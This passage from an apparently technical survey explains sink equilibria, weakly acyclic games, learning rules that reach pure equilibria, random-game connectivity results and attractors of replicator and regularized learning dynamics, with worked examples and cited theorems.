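At a pure equilibrium the left side is at least zero, so the social value is at least λ/μ of the optimum. Smoothness alone does not guarantee sinks any positive fraction of the optimum. The three-by-three game from the previous section is smooth with λ = 1 and μ = 2, which guarantees at least half the optimum at any pure equilibrium of a game with these parameters, but its only sink has a social value of 0.

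Konda and colleagues therefore add the assumption that each agent's payoff is close to the social value. If it differs from γ(s) by at most a share β at every profile, and best responses are always unique, the average social value in any sink is at least

(λ − 4βn)/μ

of the optimum, where λ and μ are smoothness parameters for the game in which every payoff equals γ. The proof again uses the fact that the average change in social value over a sink is zero.

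In one application, robots choose which areas of a habitat to monitor, each using its own noisy estimates of the areas' values. Here λ = 1 and μ = 2, so perfect estimates would guarantee half the optimum. With five robots, 20 areas and unbiased, normally distributed errors, the formula guarantees more than zero only if the standard deviation of each estimate is below about 0.3% of the true value, a precision few field measurements reach.

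A second version of the theorem limits the ratio between payoff and social value, and it never falls to zero. Konda and colleagues apply it to agents that choose between two radio channels to avoid interfering with each other. If each estimate of the interference between two agents is between α and 1/α times the true value, the guaranteed share of the optimum is

1/(3α² + (1 − α²)n).

With α = 0.9, this bound is 23% for 10 agents and 5% for 100. With perfect estimates it is only a third, but a simple argument then gives a half. If more than half of an agent's potential interference came from its own channel, switching would raise the social value.

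Both guarantees weaken as the number of agents grows. Konda and colleagues point out that their proof assumes the worst possible misalignment at every profile, which most natural games would not have, so actual losses may be much smaller.

They also prove that, with smoothness alone, every sink contains at least one profile worth λ/μ of the optimum if agents may make any better response, including switches that leave their payoff unchanged. From any profile in the sink, let the agents switch one at a time to their strategies in o whenever this does not lower their payoff. After at most *n* switches, they reach a profile where no agent would do better with its strategy in o. The smoothness inequality applies there as it does at an equilibrium. In the three-by-three game, these moves add the optimal profile, Top–Left, to the sink. But the theorem does not limit how rarely play visits the good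 profile, so it gives no bound on the long-run average.

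## Choosing a rule of play that reaches equilibrium

Every strategy profile of a weakly acyclic game has a path to a pure equilibrium, but whether the players follow such a path depends on the rule that decides who moves and which strategy the mover picks. Some rules require players to know a lot about the game and each other, while others require only a record of their own payoffs.

### Why random moves arrive

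In a rule of play based on a graph of moves, such as the better-response graph, each step either follows an arc or stays at the current profile. If every arc has a fixed positive probability, play reaches a pure equilibrium with probability 1 from every starting profile exactly when the game is weakly acyclic in that graph.

Play in a weakly acyclic game reaches a pure equilibrium with probability 1. This follows from two earlier results, that play ends in a sink with probability 1 and that a game is weakly acyclic exactly when all its sinks are pure equilibria. If a game has a sink with more than one strategy profile, play that starts there never reaches a pure equilibrium.

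In a weakly acyclic game, a tighter bound than the earlier one applies to the waiting time. Let p be the smallest probability of any arc, and let L be the largest number of moves that separates any profile from its nearest equilibrium. Within any L steps, play reaches an equilibrium with probability at least p^L, so the chance that it has not arrived after kL steps is at most

(1 − p^L)^k.

In the H, T, X game, suppose each player is equally likely to get the next turn and chooses uniformly among their better responses. The least likely arcs are Row's two moves from HT, each with probability ¼, so p = ¼. The profile farthest from XX is TT, five moves away, so L = 5. The bound after 5k steps is then (1023/1024)^k, which allows an average wait of up to 5,120 steps. The actual average from TT is 34. The bound is loose because it uses the lowest move probability for every move and ignores longer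 routes.

Counting passages through HT is more accurate, because play can leave the loop only there. At HT, Row switches to X with probability ½, which brings play to XT. Both players want to move at XT, and Column goes first with probability ½, which brings play to XX. Each passage through HT therefore leads to XX with probability ¼ before play returns to the loop. After ten passages, (¾)¹⁰ or about 5.6% of runs have still not reached XX. If the players make only best responses, the arc from HT to XT has probability zero, and play that starts in the loop never reaches XX.

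The probabilities may change over time as long as they never fall below some positive p. Suppose instead that Row becomes steadily less willing to take the smaller gain, so that the chance of escape is ¼ on the first passage, 1/16 on the second and 1/4ʲ on the *j*-th. Escape remains possible on every passage, but play has a 69% chance of circling forever.

### Taking turns

The simplest order of play is a fixed rotation. Each player must know their own payoffs and the others' current strategies, and keep to the order. If the game is acyclic under best response, every rotation ends at an equilibrium. In random potential games, a rotation reaches equilibrium faster on average than any other order, according to a proof cited in *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021).

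If best responses can cycle, the order in which players move may decide whether they reach an equilibrium. In the three-node network from the section on testing weak acyclicity, suppose nodes 1 and 2 start on their direct links and node 3 starts by sending its traffic through node 2. If the nodes take turns in the order 1, 3, 2, they follow the six-move cycle forever. In the order 1, 2, 3, node 1 switches to its favourite path, node 2 keeps its direct link, node 3 switches to its direct link, and node 1 then returns to its own. All three nodes now use their direct links, which is the equilibrium.

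Random turns remove this dependence on the order. If each of *n* players moves next with probability 1/*n*, every arc has a positive probability, and play reaches an equilibrium in every game that is weakly acyclic under the kind of move the players make. A designer who can forbid moves can guarantee an equilibrium without randomness by using the priority rules described earlier.

### Moving at the same time

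Without a timetable, players may move simultaneously, which can prevent them from reaching an equilibrium even in a simple game. Suppose two players each choose left or right and both want to match. If they start on different sides and both switch at every step, they swap sides forever.

*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2023) discusses a well-known remedy called inertia. In each round, each player independently makes a best response to the last profile with a fixed probability between 0 and 1, and otherwise keeps the same strategy. If both people in the example switch with probability ½, there is a ½ chance each round that exactly one of them switches, so they match after two rounds on average.

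Peyton Young proved in 2004 that this rule reaches a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in every game that is weakly acyclic under best response. This works because any single player has a positive chance of being the only one to move, so every arc of the best-response graph has positive probability. Simultaneous moves can only add paths. A version with better responses works the same way for games that are weakly acyclic under better response.

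The proof gives little assurance that the rule will reach an equilibrium quickly. If 50 players want to move and each does so with probability ½, the probability that a particular player moves alone is 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion. Other combinations of moves may also lead towards an equilibrium, but Johnston and colleagues expect the rule to take exponentially long in general.

### Learning from a finite memory

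*The Evolution of Conventions* presents a model Young called adaptive play, in which players choose a best reply to a random sample from a limited record of recent rounds. One player can change strategy while another does not, because their samples may differ.

If the game is weakly acyclic in Young's sense and players sample a small enough part of the record of past play, they settle on a strict equilibrium with probability 1.

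Young also studied players who occasionally make mistakes. Mistakes can move the group from one equilibrium to another, so play no longer settles permanently. But when mistakes are very rare, players in a coordination game typically spend almost all their time at one particular equilibrium. Young gives a method for calculating which one.

### Knowing only one's own payoffs

All these rules require a player to work out what payoffs other strategies would have given. Marden and colleagues study players who know only their own past strategies and the payoffs they received. These players don't need to know the payoff function, or even that other players exist.

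In the rule designed for weakly acyclic games, each player has a usual strategy and remembers its last payoff. The player repeats that strategy in most rounds but occasionally tries another at random, and switches only if the new one gives a higher payoff. Players following this rule can leave the loop in the H, T, X game. At HT, Row may try X, find that it gives 1 instead of 0, and keep it without discovering that T gives 2.

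In games that are weakly acyclic under better response, if players experiment rarely enough, play is at a pure equilibrium in any sufficiently late round with a probability as close to 1 as the designer wants. This guarantee is weaker than settling permanently, since the experiments never stop. If 100 players each experiment independently in 1% of rounds, only 37% of rounds have no experiments. Lowering the rate to 0.1% raises that share to 90%, but each player then waits 1,000 rounds on average between experiments.

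Noise makes such comparisons less reliable, because a strategy may seem better only by luck. The rule that Marden and colleagues give for noisy payoffs has players explore in synchronised phases. Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*, replaces this coordination with gradual learning. Each player keeps a probability for every strategy and an aspiration level, which is a slowly updated average of past payoffs. One round works as follows:

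1. The player picks a strategy according to the current probabilities or, with a small probability λ, picks one uniformly at random.
2. The player observes a payoff *u*, which includes some noise.
3. The strength of reinforcement φ equals *u* if *u* is at least the aspiration level ρ. Otherwise it is *u* − ζ(ρ − *u*), where ζ sets the penalty for disappointment, or a small positive minimum if that is larger.
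4. If the chosen strategy had probability *x*, its new probability is *x* + εφ(1 − *x*), where ε is a small step size. The other probabilities shrink in proportion.
5. The aspiration level moves towards *u* by a much smaller step.

For example, a player might have two equally likely strategies, an aspiration level of 0.8, a step size of 0.1 and ζ = 2. A payoff of 1 raises the chosen strategy's probability from 50% to 55%. A payoff of 0.6, which is below the aspiration level, still raises it, but only to 51%, whereas the older rule without aspirations would raise it to 53%. Because each step is small, one lucky measurement changes the probabilities little.

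Chasparis proves that in weakly acyclic games with positive payoffs, play concentrates on the pure equilibria in the long run if the steps and the bounded noise are small enough and random choices become very rare. Individual runs may still leave an equilibrium, as with the experiments of Marden and colleagues. If some payoffs are too low, it is easy to add a constant to all of them without changing the graph of moves. It may be harder to know in advance whether the noise is small enough.

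### Reaching beyond weakly acyclic games

In some games that are not weakly acyclic, play can still reach a pure equilibrium if dissatisfied players may also try worse strategies. Under the satisficing rule of Yongacoglu and colleagues, a player who is making a best response keeps the same strategy, while any other player may switch to any strategy. A game is "generalized weakly acyclic" if, from every profile, some sequence of these moves leads to a pure equilibrium. A randomised version of the rule reaches an equilibrium with probability 1 from every starting profile in exactly these games.

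In their three-by-three game, Top–Left is an equilibrium that pays each player 9. Play can reach it from Middle–Centre, where Row is satisfied with 2 and Column is dissatisfied with 1. Column may try Left, even though this reduces both players' payoffs to 0. Row then becomes dissatisfied too and may switch to Top, which brings them to the equilibrium.

The same method works in any two-player game with a strict equilibrium (a*, b*). If Column is dissatisfied at some profile, Column may switch to b*. If Row is not already playing a*, Row is now dissatisfied, because a* is the only best response to b*, and Row may switch to a*. If only Row is dissatisfied at the start, the roles are reversed. Play can therefore always reach an equilibrium in at most two moves.

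A player using this rule needs to know whether the current strategy is a best response, but not which alternatives are better. Players must also accept moves that make them worse off for a time, so the rule is easier to justify for programmed agents than for competing firms.

With more players, satisficing can fail. In the four-player ring game from the section on structure, exactly one player is dissatisfied at each profile of the eight-move cycle, and that player's only alternative is the next move of the cycle. Play therefore never reaches the equilibrium 1111.

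The ring game also illustrates a broader impossibility result by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell. Suppose each player chooses, possibly at random, using only their own payoffs and the latest profile, and that this rule always settles on a pure equilibrium if the game has one. At 1000, only player 2 gains by moving. Now suppose player 2's payoffs are changed so that 1000 becomes the only equilibrium. Play must then stay at 1000, so players 1, 3 and 4 must keep their strategies there. Their choices don't depend on player 2's payoffs, so they must also keep their strategies at 1000 in the original game. From 1000, play can therefore only stay put or move to 1100. The same argument applies at every profile of the cycle, so play that starts on the cycle never leaves it and never reaches the game's equilibrium.

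Johnston and colleagues list several ways around this result. If players remember the last two profiles instead of one, some rules settle on a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. In Young's trial-and-error learning, players use only their own payoffs. The designer can tune this rule so that, in every game with a pure equilibrium and no ties, play spends as large a share of the time as desired at a pure equilibrium. The players never stop experimenting, though, and Yakov Babichenko proved that no rule based only on a player's own payoffs and past choices can settle permanently in all these games.

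| Rule | What players need | Games covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed turns | Own payoff function, others' current strategies, a timetable | Acyclic under the moves used | Settles on an equilibrium |
| Random turns | Own payoff function, others' current strategies, a random draw | Weakly acyclic under the moves used | Settles with probability 1 |
| Best response with inertia | Own payoff function, others' latest strategies | Weakly acyclic under best response | Settles with probability 1 |
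| Adaptive play | Own payoff function, a sample of recent play | Weakly acyclic in Young's sense | Settles on a strict equilibrium with probability 1 |
| Payoff-only experiments | Own past strategies and payoffs | Weakly acyclic under better response | At an equilibrium most of the time |
| Aspirations | Own past strategies and noisy payoffs | Weakly acyclic with positive payoffs and small noise | At an equilibrium most of the time |
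| Satisficing | Whether the current strategy is a best response | Generalized weakly acyclic | Settles with probability 1 |

These results don't guarantee that play reaches equilibrium quickly. In *Stochastic Learning Dynamics and Speed of Convergence in Population Games*, Arieli and Young study large populations whose members switch to better replies at random. In weakly acyclic games, the time needed to come close to an equilibrium can grow exponentially with the size of the population if separate random shocks affect each person's choices.

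### Random games with many players

To find out how common weakly acyclic games are, researchers draw every payoff independently from a continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero and every combination of preference orders is equally likely. The share of games with a pure equilibrium approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as the number of players grows or as the number of strategies grows for at least two players.

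Johnston and colleagues call a game connected if best responses lead from every non-equilibrium profile to every pure equilibrium, a stronger property than weak acyclicity. They prove that, among games with *n* players and at least one pure equilibrium, the connected share is at least 1 − e^(−cn) for some positive constant *c*. The theorem requires each player to have at most a small multiple of √(*n*/log *n*) strategies. In simulations with 10,000 games of each size, the share was close to 1 even for fairly small games.

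Connections are common because *n* lines run through each profile, one for each player. On some lines the profile is the best response, so arcs lead to it from the other profiles on the line, while on the remaining lines an arc leads away from it. When *n* is large, nearly every profile has many arcs in both directions, and these profiles form one giant component. A pure equilibrium is the best response on all its lines, so many arcs lead to it, and some of them very probably come from profiles that the giant component can reach.

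Acyclic games, by contrast, become very rare as games get larger. If all but two players keep their strategies fixed, and the other two have two strategies each, the four remaining profiles form a cycle with probability ⅛. A game with ten players and two strategies each contains 1,280 such sets of four profiles whose chances of forming a cycle are independent, so the probability that none does is about 10⁻⁷⁴. In a typical large game with an equilibrium, play can therefore reach it, but may encounter many cycles along the way.

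In a connected game with several equilibria, a planner who controls the order of best responses can steer play from any non-equilibrium profile to the equilibrium they prefer. If the game is only weakly acyclic, the planner may be unable to reach some equilibria.

### Fixed turns and random turns

Because cycles are so common, the order of play makes an extreme difference. Heinrich and colleagues prove that, with more than two players, the chance that fixed turns reach an equilibrium tends to zero as the game grows. Let *q* be the number of profiles divided by the largest number of strategies that any player has. The chance lies between

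1/(4√(*nq*)) and 6*n*√(log *q*)/√*q*.

For 50 players with two strategies each, the upper bound is less than 1 in 13,000. With random turns, play in such games very probably reaches an equilibrium if there is one.

A fixed rotation is so much worse because play gets stuck in a cycle once a player faces a combination of the others' strategies that they already faced on an earlier turn. The player makes the same choice as before, and the turn order is fixed, so play repeats forever. In a random game, this usually happens after on the order of √*q* rounds. The chance of hitting an equilibrium in any one round is of order 1/*q*, so the total chance is of order 1/√*q*, up to factors that depend on *n*.

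Heinrich and colleagues also simulated three-player games with timetables between the two extremes. They drew a random sequence of turns and repeated it forever. Play reached an equilibrium more often with longer sequences, but the successful runs took more steps on average.

With two players, the choice between fixed and random turns doesn't affect whether play reaches an equilibrium. Picking the same player twice in a row changes nothing, because that player is already making a best response. Random turns therefore visit the same profiles but take about twice as long. If each player has *m* strategies, the probability of reaching an equilibrium is close to √(π/*m*) for large *m*, which is 18% for 100 strategies and 1.8% for 10,000.

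### Two players and three players with many strategies

Johnston and colleagues extended their results in 2026 to games where the number of strategies *k* is large compared with the number of players *n*. Their proof works backwards from an equilibrium. On any line through the equilibrium, the other *k* − 1 profiles each have an arc to the equilibrium. Each of these profiles also lies on *n* − 1 other lines and is the best response on each with probability 1/*k*. One line therefore leads back to about *n* − 1 further lines on average, each of which leads back to about *n* − 1 more, and so on.

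With two players, the average is 1. A random family tree in which each member has one child on average eventually dies out, and the backward search likewise ends after finding only a small part of the game. With three players, the average is 2, and the search from a single line dies out with probability 0.203. The search from an equilibrium dies out only if the searches from all three lines do, which has probability 0.203³, or about 0.8%. Otherwise, the equilibrium is almost certainly reachable from every non-equilibrium profile.

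Among games with a pure equilibrium, the share that are not connected approaches 1.32% for three players and 0.002% for four as *k* grows. A game with an unreachable equilibrium may still be weakly acyclic if play can reach another equilibrium. The same theorem implies that only about 0.5% of three-player games with an equilibrium are not weakly acyclic. As the number of players grows, the share of games that are not connected approaches zero, however many strategies each player has.

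### Better responses in two-player games

*When "Better" is better than "Best"* proves that random better responses reach a pure equilibrium in nearly all large two-player games that have one. Best responses fail to reach a pure equilibrium in most large two-player games.

The difference arises because better-response play is harder to trap than best-response play. In a game with 100 strategies per player, the four profiles where two rows cross two columns can trap better-response play only if they have the two highest payoffs on each of those four lines. The probability of this is 1 in 4,950 for each line, so fewer than one game in 24 million has such a sink. A best-response cycle requires only the single highest payoff on each line to be in the right place, and the average game has about 0.49 cycles of four profiles. Larger better-response sinks are possible, but the proof shows that they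 are also very unlikely in a game with a pure equilibrium.

The next table shows the approximate share of random games with a pure equilibrium in which play reaches one from a typical starting profile.

| Size of game | Fixed turns, best responses | Random turns, best responses | Random turns, better responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, very many strategies | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 100% |
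| Three players, very many strategies | Near 0 | 99.5% | At least 99.5% |
| Very many players, few strategies | Near 0 | Near 100% | Near 100% |

### Counting the cycles

*Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, from October 2026, counts the cycles that trap best-response play in two-player games. With independent payoffs, the number of cycles containing 2ℓ profiles approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1/ℓ, for fixed ℓ of at least 2. The chance of at least one four-profile cycle is therefore about 39%. The number of pure equilibria is also approximately Poisson, with mean 1.

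In these games, every best-response sink is either a pure equilibrium or a single cycle. The average number of sinks grows like half the natural logarithm of the number of strategies *m*, while the average number of equilibria stays at 1, so cycles make up a larger share of the sinks as *m* grows.

The paper also compares games in which one player's payoffs determine the other's. In a symmetric game, swapping the players' strategies swaps their payoffs. In an antisymmetric game, it also changes the payoffs' signs. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and in a common-interest game both always receive the same payoff.

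| Type of game | Average number of pure equilibria | Average number of sinks, for large *m* | Profiles in the longest cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent payoffs | 1 | ½ log *m* | Order √*m* |
| Symmetric | 2 − 1/*m* | ¾ log *m* | Order √*m* |
| Antisymmetric | 1 − 1/*m* | ½ log *m* | Order √*m* |
| Zero-sum | (*m*!)²/(2*m* − 1)! | ½ log *m* | Order √*m* |
| Common-interest | *m*²/(2*m* − 1) | *m*²/(2*m* − 1) | No cycles |

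With ten strategies per player, a random common-interest game has 5.3 pure equilibria on average, and best responses always reach one. A random zero-sum game of the same size has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of having any pure equilibrium.

### Why real games may differ from random ones

For two players, even a small chance of identical payoffs can reverse the result. Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022), in *Best-Response Dynamics in Two-Person Random Games with Correlated Payoffs*, give both players the same payoff at each profile with probability *r* and draw their payoffs independently otherwise. As the number of strategies grows, the probability that best responses reach a pure equilibrium approaches 1 for every positive *r*, but approaches 0 if *r* is zero.

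A rough calculation explains the change. When Row moves to a best response, the new payoff is the highest of *m* draws. With probability *r*, Column receives the same payoff, which is then also Column's highest about half the time. Each move therefore reaches an equilibrium with probability about *r*/2, instead of 1/*m* when payoffs are independent. If *r* is 1%, this takes about 200 moves on average. Play with independent payoffs typically enters a loop after about √(π*m*) moves, so with common interest this weak, play usually reaches an equilibrium before looping only when each player has well over 10,000 strategies.

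Games in practice often have structure that random draws almost never produce, as in the congestion games described earlier. Johnston and colleagues defend equal weights by arguing that nobody knows in advance which structures deserve more, but they acknowledge that the choice determines what counts as typical. They suggest studying connectedness separately in anonymous games and in games where players affect only their neighbours.

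Continuous random payoffs also exclude ties, which are common when players move in sequence, as in the perfect-information game described earlier. Johnston and colleagues know of no results on connectedness for games with ties and more than two strategies per player.

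## Using sinks to predict where learning ends

The players in earlier sections mostly switch between pure strategies. Many learning algorithms instead shift probabilities gradually, with all players adjusting at once, so play passes through mixed profiles that do not appear in the graph. Sinks still restrict where such play can end, but the outcome sometimes depends on the sizes of the payoffs.

### Two models of gradual learning

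In the replicator dynamic, the best-known model of this kind, player *i* plays strategy *s* with probability xᵢ(s), which changes at the rate

xᵢ(s) · [uᵢ(s, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x)].

Here uᵢ(x) is the player's expected payoff at the mixed profile x, and uᵢ(s, x₋ᵢ) is the expected payoff from playing *s* against the others' current mixed strategies. A strategy's probability grows if its expected payoff is above the player's average and shrinks if it is below. If a strategy has probability 0.1 and expected payoff 3, and the average is 2, its probability grows at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time. A strategy with probability zero stays at zero.

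The equation began as a model of evolution, but Biggar and Shames explain that it also describes learning. It is the continuous-time limit of multiplicative weights, an algorithm in which a player repeatedly multiplies each strategy's weight by a factor that increases with its payoff.

Follow-the-regularized-leader is a broader family of rules. Each player keeps a running total y(s) of what every strategy would have earned so far, and chooses the probabilities x(s) that maximise

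Σₛ y(s)x(s) − h(x).

The function h, called the regularizer, penalises putting most of the probability on a few strategies. If h(x) = Σₛ x(s) log x(s), each probability is proportional to e^(y(s)), and play follows the replicator dynamic. If h(x) is half the sum of the squared probabilities, a strategy's probability can fall to zero and later rise again.

In the long run, a player who follows any of these rules earns on average at least as much as any single strategy would have earned against the same play by the others. Such players could not stay in the sink of the game where 100 players choose to be responsible or irresponsible, because each averages 0.02 there and the responsible strategy guarantees 1. That was a sink under best responses. The results on learning use the better-response graph, usually with each tie as two arcs, and in the rest of this section "sink" means a sink of that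 graph.

### Attractors and spans

An attractor is a closed set of mixed profiles that play never leaves and that draws in all play from some region around it. Play that starts close enough to the attractor also stays close. An attractor is minimal if it contains no smaller attractor.

To compare attractors with sinks, we need to turn a set of pure profiles into a region of mixed ones. The span of a set H consists of all mixed profiles that give positive probability only to pure profiles in H. If H is made up of two profiles that differ in one player's strategy, its span is the line segment between them. If H is made up of all four profiles of a two-by-two subgame, its span is a square.

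The span of the six-profile cycle in Shapley's game consists only of the six segments along the cycle. For example, if Row mixes A and B while Column mixes B and C, they play BB with positive probability, and BB is not in the cycle.

### Why every attractor contains a sink

In 2019, Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras proposed that game theorists treat the outcomes of learning as the meaning of a game, and suggested sinks as stand-ins for the attractors of the replicator dynamic. That same year, they worked with Shayegan Omidshafiei and other colleagues to apply this idea in α-Rank, a method that ranks game-playing programs by how often they appear in a random walk on the profiles.

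Biggar and Shames proved in 2023 that every attractor of the replicator dynamic contains at least one sink. The proof has two main steps:

1. Every attractor contains a pure profile. In suitable coordinates, the replicator dynamic preserves volume, so play cannot shrink onto a set that lies entirely among fully mixed profiles. The same is true within every subgame.
2. If an attractor contains a pure profile, it also contains every profile reachable from it. On the segment between two profiles joined by an arc, only one player's probabilities change, and they move towards the higher payoff. If the two profiles tie, every point on the segment is at rest, so an attractor that contains one end must contain the whole segment.

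The attractor therefore contains a nonempty closed set of pure profiles, which includes a sink. Since minimal attractors do not overlap, a game has no more minimal attractors than sinks. A fully mixed equilibrium is never an attractor by itself.

Abbadi and colleagues show that an attractor must also contain the sink's whole span. Therefore, if all the profiles of a game form one sink, the only attractor is the entire space of mixed profiles. This holds for Basu and Weibull's three-by-two game, where better responses connect all six profiles, so the theorem does not narrow down where play is likely to go.

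Play may end in a smaller region than the sink. Biggar and Shames give a two-by-three game whose only sink contains every strategy profile, although one of the column player's strategies always gives a lower payoff than another. The replicator dynamic eliminates that strategy whenever all strategies start with positive probability.

### The one-to-one conjecture and its failure

These results left open whether each minimal attractor contains exactly one sink and each sink lies in a minimal attractor. Biggar and Shames conjectured that this is so and, more strongly, that the minimal attractors are exactly the spans of the sinks. Both conjectures hold in potential games and in two-player zero-sum games, but Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) proved in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* that both are false in general.

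The stronger conjecture can fail in a two-by-two corner of a larger game. Suppose both players get 1 at Top–Left and Bottom–Right and 0 at Top–Right and Bottom–Left. Suppose also that arcs elsewhere in the game join Top–Left, Bottom–Right and Top–Right into a sink that excludes Bottom–Left.

At Top–Right, both players want to move. In the graph, one moves first, and the other then has no reason to move within this corner. Under the replicator dynamic, both shift at once. If they shift equally fast, they approach the mixture in which all four profiles have probability ¼. This mixture is outside the sink's span because it gives Bottom–Left positive probability. Play can start arbitrarily close to Top–Right and approach this mixture, so any attractor that contains Top–Right must also contain the mixture.

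Biggar and Papadimitriou call a point like Top–Right a local source. A local source is a pure or mixed profile in the sink's span that also belongs to some subgame extending beyond the span. In that subgame, each player would gain by switching from the profile to any strategy they are not using. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that if a sink has a local source, its span is not an attractor.

The weaker conjecture could still have been true if every such attractor were slightly larger than the span of one sink. Their three-player counterexample rules this out. It has two sinks, and a 2×2×2 subgame with strategies 0 and 1 connects them: 000 belongs to one sink and 111 to the other. In this subgame, every player gets 1 if an odd number of players choose 1, and 0 otherwise. The argument then goes as follows:

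1. At 000, each player gains by switching to 1. After one switch, everyone gets 1, so nobody gains by making another move within the subgame. It therefore contains no path from 000 to 111, and none exists in the full game because the two profiles belong to different sinks.
2. Now let all three players choose 1 with the same probability *w*. Choosing 1 instead of 0 gains a player 1 if the other two match and costs 1 if they differ. The expected gain is w² + (1 − w)² − 2w(1 − w) = (1 − 2w)².
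3. The replicator dynamic therefore changes *w* at the rate w(1 − w)(1 − 2w)². This rate is zero at 0, ½ and 1 and positive everywhere between them.
4. If *w* starts just above 0, it rises towards ½. An attractor that contains 000 must therefore contain the profile where every player mixes equally.
5. If *w* starts just above ½, it rises towards 1. The attractor must therefore also contain 111, and with it the second sink.

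So one attractor contains both sinks. If play starts near 000 and follows the equation exactly along this line, it only approaches ½ and needs a small disturbance to continue to 111. Attractors have to allow for such disturbances.

This construction does not work with two players, because any two-player subgame with a source and a sink also has a path from the source to the sink. Biggar and Papadimitriou instead build a two-player game in which play can pass from one sink to another through a chain of three mixed rest points, if the payoffs have suitable sizes.

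### When the arcs are enough

Abbadi and colleagues prove that if a sink is a product set, meaning it consists of every combination of strategies from a fixed subset for each player, then its span is stable and attracts nearby play under all the follow-the-regularized-leader rules they study. The simplest such sink is a strict equilibrium.

The arcs are also enough to identify an attractor when a sink is a single cycle. In February 2026, Biggar and Papadimitriou proved that the span of such a sink is an attractor of the replicator dynamic, whatever the sizes of the payoffs. A cycle of four profiles contains every profile of a two-by-two subgame, so its span is the whole square. The span of a longer cycle consists of the line segments joining its consecutive profiles.

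The proof tracks the players' running totals round the cycle under a continuous version of fictitious play. A matrix for each arc updates the totals from one switch to the next, and multiplying these matrices gives the effect of a full round. In a longer cycle that is a sink, the time a round takes eventually grows by a constant factor each round, so the players' average past play never settles. In Shapley's game with payoffs of 0, 1 and 2, each stay at a profile eventually lasts about 2.55 times as long as the previous one, so each round takes about 273 times as long as the one before.

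The same matrix gives a stability test for cycles that are not sinks. Such a cycle is stable if the matrix has a real eigenvalue that is greater than 1 and larger in absolute value than all the others, and if the corresponding eigenvector implies a positive length of stay at each profile. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that the same cycles are stable under continuous fictitious play and the replicator dynamic. Play from a whole region of starting points can therefore follow a cycle forever even though arcs lead out of it.

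### Learning in weakly acyclic games

Abbadi and colleagues prove that if a game has no ties and is weakly acyclic under better response, its minimal attractors are exactly its strict equilibria. Their result covers the replicator dynamic and similar rules that never reduce a positive probability to zero. Any attractor contains a sink, and every sink of such a game is a strict equilibrium. That equilibrium is itself an attractor, so a minimal attractor contains nothing else.

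As the previous section showed, most large random games with a pure equilibrium are weakly acyclic. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that learning reaches an equilibrium from every starting point, or even from most of them.

The H, T, X game shows why, once small changes to its payoffs remove the ties. XX is then its only minimal attractor. But suppose both players start with nearly equal probabilities of H and T and a very small probability of X. X then gives each player a lower average payoff than H or T, as it does in the game's coin-toss equilibrium. Both probabilities of X shrink towards zero, and play cycles between H and T forever.

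The H and T square is still not an attractor, because play can leave it near HT, where Row earns 2 from T and 1 from X. If Row starts with a much smaller probability on T than on X, Row can shift to X before T catches up, and Column then moves to X as well. The four-profile loop is not a better-response sink, yet play from a whole region of mixed profiles stays near its span.

Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that continuous fictitious play follows a given loop of four profiles forever from some region of starting points exactly when the game has a Nash equilibrium that gives positive probability to those four profiles and no others. Biggar and Shames cite a nine-by-nine weakly acyclic game, due to Dean Foster and Peyton Young, in which ordinary fictitious play can follow a cycle of 18 profiles forever.

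### Pseudoconvexity

If a sink is neither a product set nor a single cycle, the payoff sizes may matter. For two-player games, Biggar and Papadimitriou's 2025 paper gives a test based on cavities, which are two-by-two subgames with exactly three profiles in the sink. To check a cavity:

1. Find the profile outside the sink, and take the profile diagonally opposite it.
2. At that opposite profile, calculate each player's gain from switching to their other strategy in the cavity. Count a loss as a negative gain.
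3. Add the two gains.

A sink is pseudoconvex if no cavity has a positive total. (The formal definition requires a negative total, but the proof and the treatment of Shapley's game also allow zero.) In a two-player game, the span of a pseudoconvex sink is an attractor of the replicator dynamic.

The corner with the local source fails the test, because each player gains 1 by leaving Top–Right, for a total of 2. In Shapley's game, AC, BA and BC form a cavity with AA. The profile opposite AA is BC, where Row would lose 1 by switching to A and Column would gain 1 by switching to A. The total is zero, as it is for every other cavity in this game.

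The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If Column's payoff at BA rises from 2 to 3, no arc changes direction, but the total at BC rises to 1 and the condition fails. The sink is still a single cycle, so its span remains an attractor by the 2026 theorem.

### A game where the payoff sizes decide

Abbadi and colleagues published a game in August 2026 with three players and two strategies each. Player 1 chooses Front or Back, player 2 chooses Left or Right, and player 3 chooses Top or Bottom. These payoffs give the same gains from every move as theirs:

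| | Front–Left | Front–Right | Back–Left | Back–Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 0, 10 | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

No arc leads to Back–Left–Bottom, and the other seven profiles form the game's only sink. The sink's span is three faces of a cube. Player 1 always plays Front on one face, player 2 always plays Right on another, and player 3 always plays Top on the third.

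When player 3 plays Top, the first two players face a version of Matching Pennies. If they both choose by tossing fair coins, player 3's expected payoff is ½ from Top and 2½ from Bottom, which gives 10 a quarter of the time. If player 3 starts with a tiny probability of playing Bottom, that probability grows while the other two stay close to even odds. The probability of Back–Left–Bottom therefore grows too, so play moves away from the span.

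The span is therefore unstable, and Abbadi and colleagues prove this for their whole family of learning rules. The attractor that contains this sink is not the span of any set of pure profiles. The point where the first two players toss fair coins and player 3 plays Top is a mixed local source, but no pure profile in the sink is a local source, so a search of pure profiles alone would miss the problem.

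### Resilience to aggregate deviations

Abbadi and colleagues also give a payoff-based test that works for any number of players. For a profile β in a set H and a profile α outside it, let

Φ(β, α) = Σᵢ [uᵢ(αᵢ, β₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(β)].

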